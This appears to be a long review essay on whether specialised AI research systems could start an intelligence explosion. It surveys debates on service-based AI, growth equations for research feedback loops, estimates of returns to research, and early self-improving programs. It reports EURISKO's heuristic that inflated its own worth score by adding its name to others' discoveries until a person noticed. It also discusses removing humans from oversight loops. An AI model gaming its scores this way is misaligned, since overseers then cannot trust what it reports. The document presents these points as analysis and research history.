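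If general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, the question is settled, because a specialised research system has general intelligence as soon as it can build whatever anyone asks for. If general intelligence means being able to do most kinds of cognitive work now, the question is more open, because a system that could train an excellent medical AI in a month isn't good at medicine today.

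Suppose a collection of AI services starts with services for AI research alone, and every service it adds is superhuman from the start. The collection becomes an AGI when it covers most kinds of cognitive work, and a superintelligence when it covers nearly all of them. AGI still comes first, but the gap might be short if research is moving fast by then. The loop in which AI services speed up AI research would still have started without general intelligence.

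### Who puts the parts together

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) accepts that the services Drexler describes may replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he doubts that developers could combine the services well enough to compete with a unified system.

Ngo uses his own essay as one example. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, reading and background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding and share it with another that writes essays. AI research has plenty of work like this. To doubt Kaplan's result, someone had to connect a detail of the learning-rate schedule with a conclusion about how large models should be. If one service had handled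 schedules and another model sizes, it isn't clear that either would have noticed the connection.

Ngo also thinks that a system able to combine modules for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow complicated plans over long periods. Such a system would start to resemble the general agent that the services were supposed to replace. He adds that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If services also turn out to share faculties, it will be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system that can learn new tasks as quickly as a person.

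Drexler answers with the example of companies. Chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers can work for the same firm while knowing little of one another's fields, and their managers need only a small part of their specialist knowledge. This is good evidence that specialists can be ignorant of most things, but it gives little support to the idea that a coordinator can be, since every manager is a generally intelligent person.

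Drexler's other example avoids that problem. In a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017, a coordinating component sent fragments of sentences to a few "experts" chosen from a pool of thousands of small networks. Nobody gave the experts different roles, but during training they came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning. So a coordinator doesn't need to be generally intelligent. However, this one learned alongside its experts on a single task, and they divided the work in ways that an engineer would have been unlikely to choose. This example fits Ngo's view as well as Drexler's. Ngo accepts a mind made of modules, but he objects to requiring that people be able to say what each module is for, because he expects a division of labour that a system learns for itself to work better.

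Integration looks like a smaller problem for AI research alone. Ngo's overseer has to combine modules for arbitrary tasks. An overseer of AI research would need a deep understanding of machine learning and some ability to plan, but it wouldn't need to know about hospitals or courts until it was time to build something for them. Integration therefore seems a more serious problem for the third link than for the first.

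People could also integrate the specialised parts themselves, and Drexler allows for this. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives two reasons to doubt that this arrangement would last. He compares "tool" AIs, which give people information to act on, with "agent" AIs, which act by themselves.

One objection is that keeping a person in the process limits its speed. If a person's decisions take up half the time, a machine that does the rest instantly can only double the speed. As the machines improve, companies gain more by removing the person. Gwern points to "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

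Acting also makes a system better at learning. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard problem and how to improve its own design. AlphaGo first learned by predicting moves from human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that people had never played. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to do nothing, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool.

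Gwern's argument, often treated as a reply to Drexler, is about whether a system acts autonomously, not how broad its abilities are. AlphaGo was an agent that could only play Go. Many of Gwern's other examples are programs that search for better network designs or training settings, which are narrow agents doing parts of AI research. If he is right, a specialised research system would probably act on its own too. A collection of specialised systems that relied on people to coordinate them would then lose to one that didn't. That would undermine Drexler's hopes for human oversight, but it wouldn't show that the winning system must be general.

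### Whether general methods beat specialised design

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and found that researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This usually helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, later did better. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs built around human understanding of the game. Sutton described similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

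The lesson seems to count against dividing intelligence into services. An engineer who decides how to divide it builds in human knowledge about how the work is organised, and a single large network that learns its own organisation might do better in the end. Ngo makes nearly the same point. He notes that end-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole path from input to output, was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks. He attributes this to people not being smart enough to understand which mental structures work best.

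But a general method can produce a narrow system. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by the same method, and the version that learned chess could play only chess. A company could follow Sutton's advice fully and still train a specialised research system, by applying a general learning method and a great deal of computation to research tasks alone. Sutton's history is evidence against parts that people design by hand, but not against specialised systems that learn.

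A more practical version of the objection concerns the cost of training. Very large runs are expensive, but a single run on broad data can produce many abilities, as GPT-3's did. If research draws on the same reasoning as other work, a specialised model would have to learn most of that reasoning anyway, so its developers would save little by leaving out other abilities. Only direct comparisons between specialised and general models can show how large the general models' advantage is.

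Sutton's lesson is also a problem for the second link. If progress comes mostly from added computation, a brilliant automated researcher with a fixed supply of chips may not accelerate it much. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, takes roughly this view in *State of play of AI progress* (2025), where he argues that current progress depends too closely on growing computation to turn into a self-sustaining loop. But someone has to discover the methods that use computation well, as the Chinchilla team did, and an automated researcher could look for more.

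### How broad a researcher has to be

Researchers write code and run experiments, but they also have to decide which problems matter, plan work that may take months, divide up computing time and abandon projects that are going badly. If these other jobs need general intelligence, a specialised research system can't exist, whether as one machine or many.

Lambert, a practitioner, objects that machine-learning research is messy work that depends on looking through data, building intuitions and sometimes committing to a large training run on a hunch. When his team was developing the model Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that a system could have reached it by steadily raising a score. He thinks systems trained to improve narrow measures might make existing models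 a bit better, but that a different kind of thinking led people to attempt GPT-3.

Daniel Paleka, another AI researcher, agrees about the difficulty. In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, he observes that when people break a large project into tasks, they are left with a lot of "dark matter" that fits no category. Nobody knows how to train a system to have taste or to come up with good ideas. He expects companies to try anyway, by rewarding systems for ideas that lead to good experimental results. But a result may arrive long after the idea, and there are few results to learn from.

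These are good reasons to think research judgement is hard to automate, but most of them have little to do with breadth. A chess grandmaster can have superb intuition about chess without being gifted at anything else, and an AI's judgement about training methods could be just as narrow. In a comment on Lambert's essay, one reader suggests training AI systems to produce insights that improve small models, or to forecast how training runs will turn out. This training may not work, and AI agents still show poor judgement in some controlled tests of research. But if it did work, it wouldn't obviously produce general intelligence, because both tasks fall within machine learning.

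Some parts of machine-learning research seem to need broad abilities. Lambert mentions a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became notorious for flattering its users. To catch that fault before release, a researcher has to notice how a conversation feels to a person, and Lambert doubts that an AI supervisor could do this. Similarly, choosing good training data about law takes some sense of good legal reasoning. These tasks matter most when building a broad model for people to use. A system meant only to build better AI researchers could postpone them, but it or its successors would eventually have to do them to reach superintelligence.

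Management may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Much of a human manager's work is recruiting people, settling quarrels and getting money from executives. A collection of AI systems could presumably do without much of this, though it would still have to share out computing power and decide which projects to stop.

Drexler replies differently, arguing that broad knowledge doesn't imply broad ability. He describes a translation service that draws on psychology, history, chemistry and engineering but uses them only to translate. Similarly, a research system could know a great deal about the world and be useful only for research. This seemed more natural in 2019 than it does now, because language models that learn about chemistry from text can usually answer questions about chemistry too. A developer who then allows such a model to work only on AI research narrows its use without narrowing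 its abilities.

Paleka's own answer is that companies can speed up research without automating research judgement. They can train AI to carry out loosely worded instructions, run experiments, look for bugs and report when something goes wrong. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time and, unlike judgement, provide plenty of examples to learn from. Companies could also record what their researchers type and train models to imitate it. This makes it more plausible that a feedback loop could start, but it doesn't show that narrow systems could sustain the loop alone, because people would still be supplying the judgement.

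### Whether AI research would be automated first

Even if a specialised research system is possible, it may arrive too late to matter. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, argue that AI will probably be doing many other jobs by the time it can fully automate research. They point out that AI research requires abstract reasoning, but also operating a computer over long stretches, making plans and judging which ideas are promising. They expect AI to acquire these other skills more slowly than reasoning, and a system that had all of them could also do a great deal of ordinary office work. They therefore expect AI to spread through much of the economy before any loop of self-improvement begins.

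AI research might still be automated early. As Aschenbrenner noted, automating it doesn't depend on progress in robotics. The work also tolerates mistakes, since a research group, unlike a surgeon, can try a hundred ideas and keep the one that works. Few laws require a human to do it. AI companies understand it better than any other occupation and have years of their own code to train on. Because they pay their researchers so much, even an expensive automated researcher could be worth running.

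Some of these reasons support the narrow claim better than others. Light regulation and high salaries affect which jobs companies hand over first, but an AI that can do legal work has that ability even if it isn't allowed to practise. Robots are also irrelevant, because general intelligence is defined by cognitive work. Tolerance for error and the supply of training data are better reasons, since they could make a system good at research while it was still unreliable elsewhere. For example, a model that has one brilliant idea in twenty might be valuable in research but far too unreliable for accounting.

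Paleka (2025) adds, in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, that every company serious about leading in AI is trying to automate one job, AI research. Apart from raising money, such a company has little reason to work on anything else until further gains in research speed become hard to find. It can then use its automated researchers to automate other jobs quickly. Teachers and novelists would therefore see a more sudden change than human AI researchers, who will have watched their own work become automated gradually.

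He supports this with a short history. Early developers trained each system for a particular task. From about 2019 to 2023, they trained on text from across the internet, and the models improved at almost everything, often without anyone intending it. He thinks improvement has since become deliberate again, because it comes from carefully chosen data and purpose-built practice environments. He also expects fewer accidental gains in future, because he sees the abilities AI still lacks as more specialised and less related to one another. If he is right, a company that built practice environments only for AI research could turn a broad system into a lopsided one.

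It is less clear how lopsided AI abilities would be. Paleka predicts a year or two in which publicly available models are "severely underelicited" outside AI research, meaning that developers haven't drawn out abilities the models already have. Such a model would look narrow from outside, but it wouldn't be a specialised research system in the relevant sense, because its underlying abilities would be broad.

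Lambert instead sees current AI as broad, improving at many tasks without becoming overwhelmingly superhuman at any one of them. AlphaGo far surpassed people because it only had to play Go. AI research is open-ended, and the parts that are easy to score, such as reducing a model's error, aren't what currently limit progress. He therefore sees no sign that language models are developing as AlphaGo did.

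Lambert and Paleka agree that AI gets good at a field mainly because researchers concentrate on it, and seldom by accident. They disagree about what companies will concentrate on. Lambert expects companies to put a growing share of their computing into serving customers, who pay for help with many kinds of work. If a company were convinced that automated research would pay for everything else, it might narrow its efforts as Paleka describes. But it would almost certainly start from a broad model, because it already has one.

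### Impossible, or only unlikely

Only the argument from breadth, and possibly Erdil and Barnett's argument, could show that a specialised research system is impossible. The argument from breadth would have to establish that good AI research takes human-level ability at *most* kinds of cognitive work, which nobody has shown. A researcher needs more than coding skill to plan a project, judge an idea and recognise flattery, but could still be worse than the median person at most other things. Erdil and Barnett may mean that any system able to do research must also have the skills to do most other jobs, which would rule out a specialised system. If they mean only that AI will probably be able to do other jobs first, their argument is about likelihood.

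Ngo says his doubts about integration are mostly about competition, and so is the practical version of the bitter lesson. Paleka and Lambert also argue about what companies will choose to build. A patchwork of services that costs more and works less well than a general system can still exist, and given enough time it might build a superintelligence. But competition matters because the claim is about what comes first. If general systems are cheaper or better at research, somebody will probably build one before the patchwork can build a superintelligence, which would make the claim false in practice.

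## Mathematical models of the feedback loop and the data behind them

A specialised research system could arrive before any general one without setting off an intelligence explosion. An explosion also requires the second link, that the feedback loop outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this mostly in words, but economists already had an equation for the balance between the two, because it also affects how fast technology improves in an ordinary economy.

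### From the growth of ideas to a feedback loop

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) covers duplicated effort. It is at most 1, and a value of 0.6 means that twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) covers ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate of technology:

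growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because the population had grown too.

AI could supply researchers without any growth in population. The Oxford researcher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that recent models use. Let A now be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it does per unit of computing, and let C be the amount of computing available. The research workforce is then L = CA. If efficiency doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

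dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and, after dividing by A again,

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

A software intelligence explosion is a large acceleration that comes from better algorithms, data and code, with no growth in hardware needed. C therefore stays fixed, and everything depends on whether λ is larger than β. If it is, the growth rate rises as A rises. If it is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if the two are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. Since β is positive, λ > β is the same condition as λ/β > 1. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or r. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which is a different number but exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.)

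Forethought illustrates the balance with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs 6 papers and takes three months, the third needs 18 and takes four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months.

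Jones's equation gives the same two outcomes. The table compares λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which give r = 1.5, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, which give r ≈ 0.67. Time is measured in units of A's initial doubling time, which is how long A would take to double if it kept growing at its starting rate.

| Time | r = 1.5: growth rate | r = 1.5: A | r = 0.67: growth rate | r = 0.67: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
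| 2 | 1.4 | 5 | 0.78 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 57 | 0.64 | 9 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 7,400 | 0.55 | 21 |
| 6.5 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.53 | 25 |
| 7.2 | infinite | infinite | 0.50 | 32 |

The two cases look similar at first. After two units of time, A is 5 in one and 3.4 in the other, a gap that would be hard to detect in noisy data. Most of the acceleration comes very late, and the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value only when AI is 100,000 times as efficient as it was at the start. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much. Forethought expects r to fall to zero as AI nears physical limits, but sees no good reason to think those limits are just above the level of the first fully automated researchers.

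An r below 1 also allows a good deal of progress before it slows. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but AI software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Whether progress that slows in this way would fall short of superintelligence depends on how much improvement superintelligence requires, which the equation doesn't specify.

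The equation also has no term for intelligence. A is the number of researchers a given stock of chips can run, and their intelligence stays the same as A grows. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but he says that nobody has modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

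### Estimating diminishing returns from past progress

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, name four frictions that could hold back the loop: diminishing returns, limits on computing and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. The group includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. It also includes Eth and Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report, so agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

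The basic equation includes only diminishing returns, represented by r. Researchers can estimate r from the years before automation, when people did the work. If the number of researchers and the level of technology both grow at steady rates, the gain from more researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of ideas. In symbols, λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. So r, which equals λ/β, is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, or roughly the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles once.

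To measure the numerator, researchers estimate how much less computing a newer system needs to match an older one. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running models of equal quality halved every 3.6 months, though part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settles on a halving time of about six months for both training and running models.

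The denominator is harder to measure because nobody has a good count of research effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), used the number of people who had published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the figures for two of them, and Forethought gives older estimates from Epoch AI for several kinds of software.

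| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
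| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – | Epoch AI, in Forethought |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration. But language models are the only field in the table whose whole range is above 1, and only barely. The range for Ho and Whitfill's third area is 0.38 to 2.71. Counting authors can also bias estimates of r in either direction. For example, if a field borrows ideas from a neighbouring one that is growing faster, the count understates the growth in effort and makes the estimate of r too high.

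Forethought argues that these figures leave out some kinds of progress. Better ways of fine-tuning a finished model or connecting it to tools add to the gains from better training and might double r, and new abilities might double it again. With those allowances, its best guess for r is between 1 and 4. The doublings are judgements rather than measurements, and they raise r from close to the threshold to comfortably above it.

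Even if r is above 1, its value alone doesn't determine how fast progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is the opposite of the duplicated effort that λ stands for in Jones's equation. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would still take only about 23 months. The assumption that r stays constant matters more, because it would have to hold while efficiency rose several hundredfold in their version and nearly four thousandfold in the slower one.

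### Whether more thinking can replace more experiments

All these estimates come from years in which AI companies were also buying far more chips. Researchers test ideas by training models, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more computing power. Forethought lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to roughly 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed, which puts the threshold in the middle of the range.

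One reason for the cut is that some ideas help only at a new scale. In a study that Tadepalli uses, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Changes that helped equally at every scale improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold in those eleven years. If software progress with fixed hardware were that slow, r would be about 0.1 and there would be no explosion. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because companies already own enough chips to benefit from ideas that work at today's scale, including ones nobody has had yet. They would still lose the gains from moving to a larger scale.

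Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), tested whether research labour can replace computing by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Above 1, a company with plenty of researchers can manage with few chips. At zero, extra researchers are useless without more chips. According to Tadepalli's summary, Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted all research computing as the input, but −0.10, which is zero within the margin of error, when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models.

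So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. If they do, better algorithms won't help much. They reduce the compute each experiment needs at a given scale, but they also make the largest models more powerful, and a fixed stock of chips can run no more experiments at that new scale than before. Chan and colleagues conclude that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion isn't possible in that case, and that nobody yet knows whether useful experiments do have to grow this way.

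Some evidence suggests that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Forethought adds that automated researchers could find bugs before starting a run, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and spend more time on methods that need few chips, such as fine-tuning. These are machine-learning skills, so a specialised research system might be unusually good at them. If it also needed less computing to run than a general model, it would leave more chips free for experiments. Limited computing is therefore a serious objection to the second link, but it applies no more to a narrow system than to a general one.

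Chan and colleagues group data with computing. They cite one projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of progress. This affects machine-learning research less than most work, because a system can generate its own attempts, run them and learn from the results.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

In Jones's equation, each improvement helps with the next one immediately, but real systems take time to train, test and install. Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop the generation time. He argues that it determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote, meaning that it approaches infinity at a finite date, as it does at 7.2 in the table above.

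In Forethought's example of an imaginary AI researcher, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months only if the 55th takes less than a second. Suppose instead that the company can install improvements only once a month, and that efficiency has already doubled ten times, so it runs about a thousand AI researchers. A month of their work brings the total to about 14 doublings. The growing workforce then brings it to about 21 after the second month and about 32 after the third. Growth is still faster than exponential, but A is finite at the end of every month, so there is no asymptote at any date.

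Ord proves more generally that A can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Generation times of 1 year, then a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to 2 years. Times of 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. No gain per generation, however large, can make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If they shrink quickly enough, adding the same small amount to A each generation is sufficient.

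In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. In his example, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster machines. The next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on, so computing speed reaches infinity after four years. Eth and Davidson suggest that training could speed up in a similar way. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could make its next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. There is time to save because, according to Chan and colleagues, training runs for the largest models can take three months or more.

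Ord doubts that anyone could keep shortening the loop indefinitely. Some loops can already take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools that surround it. But those cover a tiny part of what makes AI better, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades. He expects each of these to reach some minimum time. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up while machines take over from people and the generation time falls, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some ceiling.

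Superintelligence would need a large but finite amount of improvement, so the claim about specialised research systems does not depend on the asymptote. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, it would deliver a decade of progress every year. His argument mainly removes a reason for thinking that r above 1 makes any level of ability inevitable by some date.

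A floor on generation time may even help the claim in one respect. If growth is still faster than exponential, each generation improves on the last by more than the one before did. In the monthly example, the steps are 4 doublings, then 7, then 11. Large steps would make it easier for a series of systems to go from below general intelligence to far above it with nothing in between. But these are steps in efficiency, and a system could take many of them without learning to do anything new.

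### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

The equation also treats enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and builds a model that separates efficiency (research output per unit of computing on tasks AI can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do).

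In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many necessary tasks. AI can do some of them, and a fixed number of people do the rest. Both groups can concentrate on the tasks that need them most, but extra work on one task only partly makes up for missing work on another. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how well one task can substitute for another. Tadepalli sets it to 0.61, where zero would mean no substitution at all.

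If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. Total research can never exceed L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and L is now the human staff. With half the tasks automated, unlimited AI labour can raise research to about six times what the staff could do alone if σ is 0.61, but only twice if σ is zero. With 90% automated, the limits are about 370 times and 10 times respectively. These are large speed-ups, but progress slows again once the company gets near the limit, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

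If only capability improves, the company runs short of AI labour, because the same chips have to cover more tasks with less computing for each. Without efficiency gains to enlarge it, the automated workforce stays the same size while the problems get harder.

Tadepalli therefore replaces the single threshold with two. Let η (eta) be the percentage by which efficiency rises when the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, and μ (mu) the percentage by which the human share of tasks shrinks. A software intelligence explosion requires both

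- efficiency returns, λη/β, above 1, and
- capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), above 1.

The slower of the two determines the overall pace in the long run, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

He estimates the efficiency returns the way others estimate r, but gives most weight to the cost of *running* a model, because that determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. Efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the staff of leading AI companies by a factor of about 2.4. His estimate of the efficiency returns is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

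To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. Anthropic has rated how far AI has automated 378 kinds of work in its own research, but it has published only totals, so he uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software. He calculates from the distribution of METR's task lengths that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

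He combines the uncertainties by drawing random values for all the inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. How fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else combined. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws where efficiency improves most slowly, compared with 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest.

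The result for capability is fragile. The 60% figure comes from the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli includes all 27 tasks above one hour, the key parameter falls from 1.31 to 0.52. Nobody has measured σ for AI research. With the lower parameter and σ at zero, the same formula gives capability returns of about 0.54, too low for an explosion.

The method also assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Doubting Kaplan's result might have taken someone an afternoon, but it was hard for other reasons. If AIs still lack that kind of judgement as their time horizons lengthen, the human share of research will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates, and capability could turn out to be the bottleneck. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model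 also leaves out computing for experiments.

Chan and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI progress could get past hard-to-automate tasks. They cite a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, who found that research on software and hardware together could grow explosively despite such tasks if automation moved fast enough. They add that there are no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

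### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

These estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research, or extrapolate a trend towards it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop is already strong enough to keep going with people still in it. It looks for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Whitfill and Cunningham introduced the paper in METR's *Notes* in July 2026. Drawing on it, Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation haven't reached the necessary level, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

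A firmer answer would need figures that AI companies mostly don't publish. Chan and colleagues want to know how each company divides its research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Ord's work suggests that even good measurements over a few years can't confirm or rule out an asymptote in growth, because that depends on how the loop behaves at every future level of ability. He would still treat accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion, and he wants companies to report their generation times as well.

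### What the loop produces if the system never broadens

One way a specialised research system could fail to broaden is by continuing to do the same part of the research, such as writing code and running experiments, while people choose the questions. Tadepalli's ceiling would then apply, and the company would get a burst of faster progress and then slow down, however cheap the system became.

Alternatively, the system might take over nearly all of machine-learning research and nothing outside it. Tadepalli's measure of capability counts only research tasks, so a system that knew nothing about medicine or law could still meet both of his conditions. This is the models' best support for the narrow route, because the second link needs breadth only within research. In his model, however, people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the explosion he describes always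 involves some human general intelligence.

The third link depends on what A measures. Ord argues that a measure of an AI's progress in a single field can go to infinity while a measure of the same AI's ability across many fields stays below some limit. He gives the engineering example of the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes, even though its reliability has only reached 100%. An AI with an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks would likewise be perfectly reliable at those kinds of computer work, but might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity.

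Ord applies the same reasoning to efficiency. Unlimited computing would solve many problems, but he isn't convinced that it would let present methods produce a system that excels at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and performance may level off on tasks without such a check. So even after an explosion in efficiency has run its course, AI might not surpass people at everything.

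Chan and colleagues try to include capability in the equation by letting A stand for training efficiency, since savings there can go into a more capable model. To keep the mathematics unchanged, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these efficiency gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Even if it is right, it concerns only how much research the better system does, so a model could do the work of a thousand times as many researchers as its predecessor without being better at anything else.

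An enormous automated workforce could set out to build a broad system, as in Chalmers's second route. The growth models make it more believable that such a workforce could exist, but they have no variable for whether it would succeed or whether it could get the data it would need from other fields. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could be superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general.

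## Specialised systems in machine learning and how they compare with general models

Nobody has built the automated workforce that the growth models describe, but since the 1970s people have been building programs that automate one piece of machine-learning research. Many of these programs found something their makers had missed, though none has started a lasting feedback loop. They are evidence mostly about the first two links, because a program that soon stops improving does so before it can become broad.

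### Programs with a narrow core

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built an early self-improving program, EURISKO, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as narrowing a rule that usually failed but sometimes worked. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as the ideas it applied them to, so it could also apply them to one another and change how it searched. Each heuristic had a "worth", a number that rose when it led to something valuable, and the program favoured heuristics with high worth.

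Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for the space war game Traveller. The fleet won a US tournament in 1981, and a new fleet won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat went through the program's results every morning and threw out the bad ones, and he gave himself 60% of the credit.

One heuristic that EURISKO invented reached almost the highest possible worth score. Lenat found that it merely added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something good. A program that can rewrite itself can also find ways to raise its score without doing the work, and in this case a person had to notice. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that EURISKO's predecessor had done well at mathematics partly by luck, because small random changes to short programs in its programming language often produced another meaningful mathematical idea. This isn't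 true of most subjects. Lenat, who came closest to building a specialised research system in the twentieth century, then spent decades on Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, because he had decided that his programs knew too little about the world.

Later researchers replaced the heuristics with neural networks. In 2016 Andrychowicz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a small network to act as an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts another network's parameters during training. They scored it by how quickly the other network's error fell. The learned optimiser beat the standard hand-designed ones on problems similar to those it was trained on, and it also worked on somewhat larger networks, but it failed when the team changed the function that the artificial neurons compute. The most ambitious successor, VeLO (2022), took about 4,000 chip-months to train. It worked well on many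 small problems without tuning but became unreliable on models with more than about 500 million parameters, far fewer than the 70 billion in Chinchilla.

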